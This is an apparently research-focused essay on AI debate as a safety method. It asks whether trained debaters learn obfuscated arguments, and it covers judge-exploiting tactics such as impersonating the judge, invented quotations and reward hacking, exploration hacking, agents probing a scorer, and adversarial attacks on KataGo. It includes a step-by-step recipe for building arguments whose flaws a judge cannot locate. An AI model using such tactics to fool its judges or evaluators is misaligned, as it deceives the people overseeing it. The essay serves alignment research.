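1. Would the debater still win if the judge reasoned perfectly from the same transcript?
2. Would the debater still win if someone correctly pointed out the flaw?
3. Could the opponent have located the flaw with its own resources?

For an obfuscated argument, the answers are yes, no and no.

The perfect judge needs a time limit, because with unlimited computing power it could factor RSA-2048 itself and no argument would fool it. Suppose it has only as much time as the real judge, but reads everything accurately, ignores tone and length, and makes no mistakes in the steps it checks. If it has time to check only 20 steps of a 1,000-step argument, it would still almost always miss a single flaw. It wouldn't be convinced that the argument was sound, but any rule that lets an honest argument of the same length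 win would let this one win too.

Pointing out the flaw to the judge shows whether a better-informed opponent would be enough to defeat the argument. If one accurate sentence defeats it, the judge only lacked information, but if the debater still wins, the problem is with the judge itself.

Whether the opponent could have found the flaw depends on its computing power, time and training. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only what it could verify with that power. An argument can therefore be obfuscated for one opponent even if a stronger one could find the flaw. An argument isn't obfuscated if the opponent overlooks a mistake it could easily have found, or runs out of words before explaining it.

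### Applying the tests

Nobody has run these tests systematically, so the table gives the most plausible answers based on the published transcripts and results. When a critic gets a correct answer rejected, the flaw is in the critique, and the proposer is the opponent who would have to find it.

| How the debater wins | Works on a perfect judge? | Works after someone points out the flaw? | Could the opponent locate the flaw? |
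|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the judge or the critic | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Emphatic language | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Very long critiques | No | Unknown | Probably |
| Invented errors and quotations | No | Less often | Yes |
| Programs that are hard to check | Perhaps | No | Probably |
| Obfuscated argument | Yes | No | No |

A perfect judge would ignore a verdict that the proposer wrote for itself. An opponent can also see the impersonation, since it is in the visible solution. The proposer stopped doing this in debate, as we'd expect if a critic can expose it, but the team hasn't established why. More generally, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents. Their account of the learned behaviours comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts.

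Emphasis is harder to counter. In the Gemini experiment, the weakened judge did better when the proposer could answer the critic's bluffs, but its verdicts still became less accurate during training. The Qwen critic tended to save its attack for the last turn, which also suggests that replies make such attacks less effective.

Very long critiques could in principle come closer to obfuscation. If a critique contains 30 objections and the judge has time to check only five, even a perfect judge might miss the one that matters. But the Gemini team attributes the critic's success to the judge's preference for longer text, which a perfect judge wouldn't have.

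Invented errors are often easy to check. One problem was to find when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence. The proposer correctly found x = 64 and x = 1/4, and separately ruled out x = 1, where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory and said the proposer hadn't shown that there were no other solutions. The normal judge went through the algebra and accepted the answer. A judge that rejected it would have made a mistake it could have avoided by checking the algebra in front of it.

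The hard-to-check programs in Wen and colleagues' study are the least clear case, because even a perfect judge with ten minutes might not untangle the code. But one of the programs passed only 27% of the full test set, so two tests drawn at random from that set would have exposed it about 93% of the time. Checking two random steps of an argument with one flaw in 1,000 steps would almost always miss the flaw. The judge would still need someone to write the tests and work out the correct outputs, which the students often failed to do. A competent critic probably could, so the program is better described as hard for that judge than as obfuscated.

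### A critic that knew the answer but couldn't convince the judge

The critic in the Gemini experiment seemed to stop improving early in training. To find out whether it could have done better, Brown-Cohen and Kenton ran a separate experiment with a frozen proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. This time the reward depended on the true answers, in one of two ways:

- **Classifying.** The critic said whether the proposer's solution was correct, and received reward if it was right about that.
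- **Convincing.** The critic argued before the frozen judge, and received reward if the judge reached the correct verdict. It had to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The critic learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy, including on new problems, but its reward rose only slowly when it had to convince the judge.

This suggests that the judge was the limiting factor. Both versions started from the same model and used the same kind of problems and solutions. The main difference was whether the critic's knowledge had to pass through the judge before it earned any reward. The team suggests that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to revise its initial assessment.

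Noise in the judge's votes could slow learning. Suppose, for illustration, that a better critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 55%, and the reward is the average of eight votes. The reward for a single critique then has a standard deviation of about 0.18, more than three times the 0.05 improvement. Training would need about 100 critiques of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. A critic that only classifies gets a reward of 1 or 0 without this noise. If a stubborn judge gives every critique the same verdict, training has no difference in reward to learn from.

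Elasky and colleagues also found that these two abilities can differ. Debate helped when the critic classified solutions better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. The comparison in the Gemini experiment is only rough, though. The team warns that the two rewards measure different tasks and aren't directly comparable, and it didn't analyse the transcripts in detail.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong is not locating the flaw

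A critic can classify a solution without understanding what is wrong with it, by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers. If it gets 704 for the secretary puzzle and the proposer got 128, it has good reason to reject the solution before reading any of the steps.

The critic has to answer one yes-or-no question to classify a solution, but the equivalent of about ten to locate a single flaw among 1,000 steps, since each answer can at best halve the number of steps left. Knowing that the conclusion is false may not help it locate the flaw.

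Barnes and Christiano explain how this can happen to a capable model. It may have learned concepts that let it answer the original question quickly, but those concepts may be useless for finding the bad step in an argument that breaks the question down in a way that doesn't match them. With the perpetual motion argument about the two pipes, for example, Barnes had good reason to reject the conclusion, but that reason didn't show which step was wrong.

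The Gemini experiment therefore tested whether the critic could recognize wrong solutions and convince the judge, but not whether it could locate the mistake. A critic that could recognize a wrong solution but not identify the error would also have struggled to convince the judge, so failure to locate flaws could partly explain the slow learning. It probably isn't the main reason, because the solutions were short, and in ordinary debates the trained critics often did point out skipped steps. The critic also had to defend correct solutions, which contain no flaw to find. Researchers could settle this by asking the critic to mark the first wrong step and comparing its choice with a reliable label.

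Even finding a flaw might not have been enough, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Asking the judge whether a particular step was valid would have been a fairer test of whether the critic could show it a flaw.

### A critic that insists there is a flaw somewhere

Getting correct answers rejected, as the Qwen critic does, is the hardest exploit to classify. Barnes and Christiano describe a very similar situation as the counterpart of an obfuscated argument. The honest debater gives a long argument for a true answer, and the dishonest one insists that it contains a flaw but can't say where. The Qwen critic's blanket condemnations sound much like the dishonest debater's claim.

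One version of the Gemini critic's instructions even recommended a mild form of this. If the critic couldn't find an error, it was told not to call the solution correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it," but to tell the judge which part to examine most closely. In one debate, the proposer had correctly solved x^y = y^x with y = ¾x. The critic named no error but asked the judge to look carefully at the derivative of (ln t)/t. The proposer replied that the derivative was the standard one, and even the weakened judge accepted the solution.

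In the theory of debate, a protocol is complete if honest debaters can win with true answers, and sound if false answers can't win. The lone policy that got 128 accepted exposed a failure of soundness, and the critics that got correct answers rejected exposed one of completeness.

Fooling a judge resembles obfuscation in its effect on completeness. If the judge gives in to someone who only insists that there is a flaw, true answers lose, whether the argument is a page long or has a million steps. Prover-estimator debate also loses completeness rather than soundness when arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

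In a comment, Irving adds that the honest argument must be compact and that the proposer must know how to answer the claims in it. Without the second requirement, one could rewrite a problem using polynomials over a finite field. This would always provide plenty of independent evidence, and so stability, but the proposer might not be able to answer the resulting claims.

Fooling a judge and winning with an obfuscated argument differ in what a better judge could do about them. Suppose a judge faces 60 honest arguments and 40 obfuscated ones, and can't tell them apart. If it accepts them all, 40 false answers win, and if it rejects them all, 60 true answers lose. If it accepts half at random, 30 true answers and 20 false ones win on average. However many it accepts, 40% of those answers will be false on average, so it can improve soundness only by giving up completeness.

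When a competition problem has a one-page solution, a careful judge can check every line, accept a correct solution and reject a wrong one, so the judge doesn't face this choice. Replacing a judge that falls for emotive language with a careful one improves both completeness and soundness.

The honest side also has a defence here that it lacks in an obfuscated debate. Barnes and Christiano's account of the problem requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent could have shown a flaw if there were one. With a one-page solution, the proposer can argue that the critic could have shown a flaw, because the critic has read every line and should be able to quote the bad one. The critics in these experiments also often made specific false claims, such as invented quotations, which the judge could check, whereas someone who says only that there is a flaw somewhere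 gives the judge nothing to check.

A judge that accepts vague objections may make obfuscation less rewarding for the proposer. When the proposer gives an obfuscated argument for a false answer, an honest critic can offer only a vague objection, which this judge would accept. The judge would also reject many true answers, so nobody would want to use it as it is. But a critic that has learned to defeat every answer is weak evidence that the proposer would benefit from obfuscation against the same judge.

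### How much should judge exploitation change our minds?

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that trained debaters would learn to obfuscate. If they would, we are 95% sure that we'd also see judge exploitation in training. If they wouldn't, we are still 90% sure that we'd see it, since nearly any imperfect judge has errors that are easier to exploit. Once we observe judge exploitation, the chance that debaters would obfuscate becomes

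(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 = 31%

The update is small because we expected to see exploitation almost as strongly with or without a tendency to obfuscate. All these figures are illustrative, and the 90% is the one to change if you disagree. If we thought exploitation had only a 60% chance of appearing without that tendency, observing it would raise the estimate from 30% to 40%. But 60% is hard to defend now, because policies that give short answers, face no opponent and have nothing to obfuscate also exploit their judges.

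With the original numbers, finding no exploitation would have been more informative, lowering the estimate from 30% to 18%. Each further example of exploitation is less informative than the last, because after the first few we expect the next experiment to show exploitation whether or not debaters would obfuscate.

A transcript that met all three tests would be much stronger evidence. If we had a 50% chance of finding one when debaters tend to obfuscate, and a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking we had found one when they don't, finding one would raise the estimated probability that they do from 30% to 81%.

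The published debates contain no clear example of obfuscation, but this isn't very reassuring. Most of the training experiments used short problems with definite answers, which leave little room for a flaw that nobody can locate. If debaters prone to obfuscation had only a 5% chance of producing a recognizable example on such problems, the absence of one would lower the estimated probability that debaters are prone to it from 30% to 29%. Irving thinks that follow-on experiments on supervising strong models have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and wants datasets designed to probe for it.

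### What judge exploitation does establish

A good reply to this calculation is that exploitation shows training optimizes for the verdict rather than the truth, and debaters would learn to obfuscate only if it did. We could stop worrying about obfuscation if training made debaters honest even where dishonesty wins, but the observed exploits show that it doesn't, at least for the judges and training methods in these experiments.

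How much this matters depends on how seriously we took the hope. Let O mean that debaters would learn to obfuscate, and V that training optimizes for the verdict even where it departs from the truth. Since O requires V, learning that V is true gives

P(O | V) = P(O) / P(V)

A 30% chance of obfuscation rises to 32% if we were already 95% sure of V, and to 50% if we were only 60% sure. Someone who expected debaters to stay honest for reasons unrelated to reward should therefore change their mind a lot. But the developers define the reward as the judge's verdict, so starting at 95% seems more reasonable. The Gemini critics that ignored their instructions to confirm correct solutions are further evidence for V, but they add little if we already believed it.

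The reply would be stronger if learning to exploit a judge made a model more likely to look for other ways to win dishonestly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton similarly worry that a coding model that repeatedly earns reward by getting around the user's intent might come to act as though the ends justify the means. Beigi and colleagues saw learned exploits spread from programming to sycophancy, so this kind of spread is possible. But nobody has shown that a debater that uses capital letters or invented quotations becomes more likely to make arguments whose flaws can't be located.

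Easy exploits could also keep obfuscation from appearing. Barnes and Christiano noted that obfuscated arguments were less obviously useful to dishonest debaters in free-form debates, because ambiguity, evasion and deliberate misinterpretation already worked well. Similarly, a trained debater has little reason to build a long, intricate argument while the judge still falls for emphatic language. If developers remove the easy exploits, obfuscation may become more attractive. Today's judges may therefore be too easy to fool to show how debaters would behave against a judge that reasons well.

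## Could reinforcement learning find an obfuscating strategy?

Even if obfuscation would win debates, the debaters would still have to discover it. Reinforcement learning makes a strategy into a habit only under three conditions:

1. The debater already tries the strategy now and then.
2. The strategy wins more often than whatever else the debater does on the same question.
3. Whatever made it win on one question also helps on others, so that the rewards add up.

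### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

Barnes came across the argument about the two pipes without planning to, but Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method for building such arguments:

1. Start with an answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
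3. Make sure that the subclaim would really support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the new claims, as many times as you like.

For example, suppose the false answer is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the subclaim is that it widens the arteries. If it doesn't widen them, the subclaim is false. If it does, something else must cancel the effect, and the step from wider arteries to lower pressure is false. A debater who knows that the drug doesn't work, but not how it affects arteries, can't tell whether to attack the subclaim or the step.

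Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Call the false answer F, and let A be a claim that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. "A ⇒ F" means that if A is true then so is F, and it is false only when A is true and F is false. The proposer claims A and A ⇒ F. It then supports each of these with two further claims, using two more 50% claims, B and C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one:

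| What is actually the case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

After ten levels of this, only one of the 1,024 claims is false. A judge would find claims like these odd, so the difficult part in ordinary language is finding subclaims that an honest debater might make.

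Nobody has measured how well the obfuscating strategy works. A reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, and was told that the team hadn't tested this systematically. The reader was also told that models might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

### Would a debater ever try it?

Following the recipe on purpose takes planning, but a debater can produce something similar by accident. If a model makes a subtle mistake on a hard problem without noticing, it has written an argument for a false answer with a flaw it can't locate. Short, crude versions should therefore appear even when the model doesn't intend to deceive.

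Long versions are much less likely to appear by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each split of a claim has a 20% chance of fitting the recipe. An argument with five such splits in a row would then appear about once in 3,000 debates, or about 32 times in a training run of 100,000 debates. An argument with ten would appear about once in 10 million debates, so the same run would probably contain none. Training could reach the long versions only if the short ones already earned more reward.

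A capable model might also work out the strategy by reasoning about how its judge decides. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the automated scorer operated. This makes it more plausible that a debater would study its judge deliberately instead of stumbling on a winning tactic. But these agents were looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer rather than debating, so their behaviour doesn't show that a debater would find arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, or that such arguments would win.

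### Would it win more often than honesty?

Consider a recursive debate in which the proposer splits a false claim in two, exactly one half is false, and the critic picks the half to dispute. Let p be the chance that the critic picks the false half. If the critic ever picks a true half, the proposer can defend it honestly from then on and win. Assuming that the critic's mistakes are independent and that the judge is always right about the last claim, the proposer wins after d splits with probability

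1 − p^d

| Number of splits | Critic guesses (p = 0.5) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 18% |

Training can find the strategy gradually if every added split helps a little. With p = 0.9, going from five splits to six raises the proposer's chance of winning from 41% to 47%. A difference of that size would reach two standard errors with about 550 debates of each kind, which is few for a training run.

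But if the proposer can already win honestly, an obfuscated argument also has to win more often than an honest one. Suppose a true answer wins 80% of the time. With p = 0.9, an obfuscated argument needs at least 16 splits to do better. The critic refutes shorter versions often enough that they do worse than honesty, so training makes them rarer, and the proposer may never reach 16 splits.

The proposer doesn't have this honest alternative on questions it can't answer. Training algorithms like the ones in the grader experiments compare several attempts at the same question. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 66% of the time. The algorithm still rewards the attempts that scored highest, and among eight wrong answers these may well be the ones with the most convoluted arguments. The pressure to obfuscate is therefore strongest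 on the hardest questions, which are also the ones where people would most want to rely on debate.

Recursion saves the honest proposer a great deal of work, but it also lets a dishonest one obfuscate with little effort. With ten levels of splits, either proposer writes only the two new claims in each round, or 20 in total, instead of over 1,000.

The critic also improves during training. If practice raised p from 0.9 to 0.95, the proposer's chance of winning after ten splits would fall from 65% to 40%. Whether the proposer learns to obfuscate then depends on whether it finds claims that confuse the critic faster than the critic learns to assess them.

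### What if the critic knows everything the proposer knows?

In self-play, one model plays both sides, or the two sides start as copies of the same model. Arnesen and colleagues expect debates between more capable models to help the judge more, as long as the ability to refute arguments grows along with the ability to make them. Self-play seems to guarantee that the two abilities grow together, since any skill the proposer has is also available to the critic.

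Shared knowledge is a good defence against a flaw that the proposer has planted. If the proposer knows that step 412 is false, a copy of the same model will probably suspect it too. This may partly explain why the Gemini proposers gave up on hiding subtle mistakes even though they were instructed to hide them. Those runs tested deliberate errors that the proposer could locate, not arguments built from claims that the proposer was itself unsure about.

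The recipe requires only that the main claim is false and that the subclaims are hard to assess. The proposer doesn't have to know where the flaw is, and if it doesn't, sharing its knowledge with the critic won't show the critic where to look.

Shared knowledge could even help the proposer. An obfuscating proposer has to predict which subclaims the critic can't assess, which takes some guesswork if the critic is unfamiliar. But a proposer debating a copy of itself can use its own uncertainty as a guide. If it gives a subclaim a 50% chance of being true, the critic probably does too.

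The critic might recognize the pattern even if it can't find the flaw. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument fits the pattern. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons may again be intuitions that the judge can't check. A dishonest critic could also claim to have such an intuition about a sound argument.

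### Would the habit carry over to other questions?

Barnes and Christiano thought their experience with people suggested that there might be fairly general dishonest strategies, and that obfuscation might not be limited to special cases such as factoring. A habit like "support your answer with claims you are unsure about, and split them as often as possible" doesn't refer to physics, and would apply to almost any question.

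But obfuscating is harder than adding the same false claim of approval to every solution, because the subclaims have to be relevant, plausible and hard to assess each time. A model that learned to do this for physics might not be able to do it for history.

Guan and Hou mention a tactic that would be easier to reuse. A proposer could support even a simple arithmetic claim with subclaims about primality or discrete logarithms, which can be extremely hard to check. The same template would work on many questions, so rewards for it would add up quickly. But a judge can also learn to recognize a template, or follow an instruction to reject it. Subclaims that fit the subject are harder to recognize, but also harder for training to discover. This doesn't rule out obfuscation, but the versions that training finds most easily are probably not the hardest for developers to stop.

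### What self-play missed in Go

The board game Go offers a test of whether a program trained by self-play discovers the strategies that would defeat it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the experiments, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In theory, idealized forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so one might expect an attacker to find few weaknesses in KataGo.

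Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

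The team then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo can beat the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

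The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the program into positions it misjudges. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although Go players had used KataGo since 2019. They expect self-play to find the easy exploits and make the program immune to them, so the remaining exploits tend to be hard to find.

Their attacker also needed weaker opponents at first. A network with random weights would have lost almost every game to the full-strength KataGo and learned little from them, so the team started it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Likewise, a debater might find an obfuscating strategy by starting against a weak critic and improving alongside it, even if it could not find one by starting against a strong critic.

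Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting such programs. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. In the second, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the third, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was responsible. Attackers got through every defence:

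| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's training compute compared with the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker from the rounds | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 | – |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the new attacker's win rate dropped to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one fixed attacker was easy. But KataGo did not learn in general that a ring can be in danger, so it lost again to slightly different rings. A human player can easily see that these rings need the same defence.

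Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. Playing only against an opponent with the same strength and approach may discourage exploration, and both sides can settle into shared mistakes with no pressure to correct them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one alternative.

The Go results make it more plausible that debaters would fail to discover obfuscation in self-play. They also show that a strategy can still work even if self-play doesn't find it. A proposer might give honest answers throughout training only because it never tried a strategy that would earn more reward. If the developer then trained a stronger proposer against the same critic, or allowed longer debates, the proposer could discover obfuscation. A training run without obfuscation is therefore weak evidence that the protocol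 discourages it.

The ring attack doesn't meet the tests for obfuscation, because KataGo had everything it needed to detect the danger and even amateurs can learn to spot it. Go is therefore evidence about how well self-play searches, but not about whether obfuscated arguments win. KataGo also started from random moves, whereas debaters start as language models trained on many human arguments, including long and faulty ones. Debaters may therefore try strategies that self-play from scratch would miss.

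### What researchers expect

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, assumes both that debaters explore adequately and that obfuscated arguments don't win. The sketch requires training to reach a local equilibrium, where further training brings little improvement. It also requires this to be approximately a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. KataGo illustrates the difference, since it looked close to unbeatable in ordinary play even though an undiscovered policy could beat it almost every time.

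The sketch's main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might withhold good objections to keep people from learning about them. The sketch therefore calls for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't missing out on a lot of reward by leaving strategies untried. It lists several ideas for getting this evidence but says no robust method exists yet.

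Better exploration helps only if honesty is the best strategy available. If obfuscation wins more often than honesty, a debater that explores thoroughly is more likely to find it. The sketch similarly says that exploring more doesn't necessarily help when the reward is bad. So if the assumption about obfuscation fails, developers can't make up for it with more exploration.

One proposed check for exploration hacking is to freeze the proposer, keep training the critic, and see whether the proposer's reward falls. This could reveal a critic that had been holding back, but it would probably miss obfuscation, because extra training wouldn't necessarily help the critic find a flaw that neither side can locate. The Go attacks suggest doing the opposite, freezing the critic and training a new proposer against it on questions with known answers. The new proposer might find ordinary exploits first,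 so someone would still have to examine how it won.

The sketch also compares a debate to a game of Go, as Irving and colleagues did in 2018. One game between strong players is evidence about which moves are good, even though it follows only one path through the tree of possible games. The ring attack weakens this analogy. The attacker beats KataGo in 97% of games but loses to amateurs, so its wins are evidence only that its moves work against KataGo. Similarly, an argument may survive a strong critic only because that critic can't detect its flaws.

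A sceptic commenting on the sketch expected two superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge rather than explain subtle truths. A co-author replied that she was also unsure, but thought recursive debate makes honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't bury it among many other claims. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about manipulation, at least if the judge is reliable on small claims, but a poor answer to obfuscation, where the debater wins because the opponent can't find the one bad claim.

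Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization finds the flaws in any fixed provider of reward, and the Go attacks on frozen programs fit that pattern. Such optimization could eventually lead debaters to obfuscate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose a learning critic to prevent this. Their experiments on short problems can't settle whether a critic can learn to counter obfuscation. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because if training fails to find a flaw, one can always say that the optimization wasn't strong enough.

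In her 2025 comment on prover-estimator debate, Barnes described the first of two hopes as being that obfuscated arguments will rarely cause trouble in practice. They may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, and she thinks it plausible that her own recipe for them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. If so, the strategy would be hard to find in training or to extend to new questions.

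Alternatively, debaters may usually have a compact and stable argument for anything they know, so honesty would win more often than obfuscation. Barnes thinks exceptions are easy to find. For example, a model might learn to translate a language correctly without seeing any translations, but be unable to give reasons a person could follow. But such cases may be rare. She also thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

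Her second hope is for a protocol that shows whether debaters could find a flaw in an argument if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, they could for the primality proof but not for the argument about factors. Obfuscation would then stop winning even if a debater tried it. The protocol wouldn't help with knowledge that has no argument people can understand, but it would let judges trust some long, fragile arguments that they now have to treat with suspicion.

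In the same discussion, another researcher proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments are available. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge couldn't see, and argue about whether it uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic wouldn't settle the debate, and the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. The researcher wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this debate.
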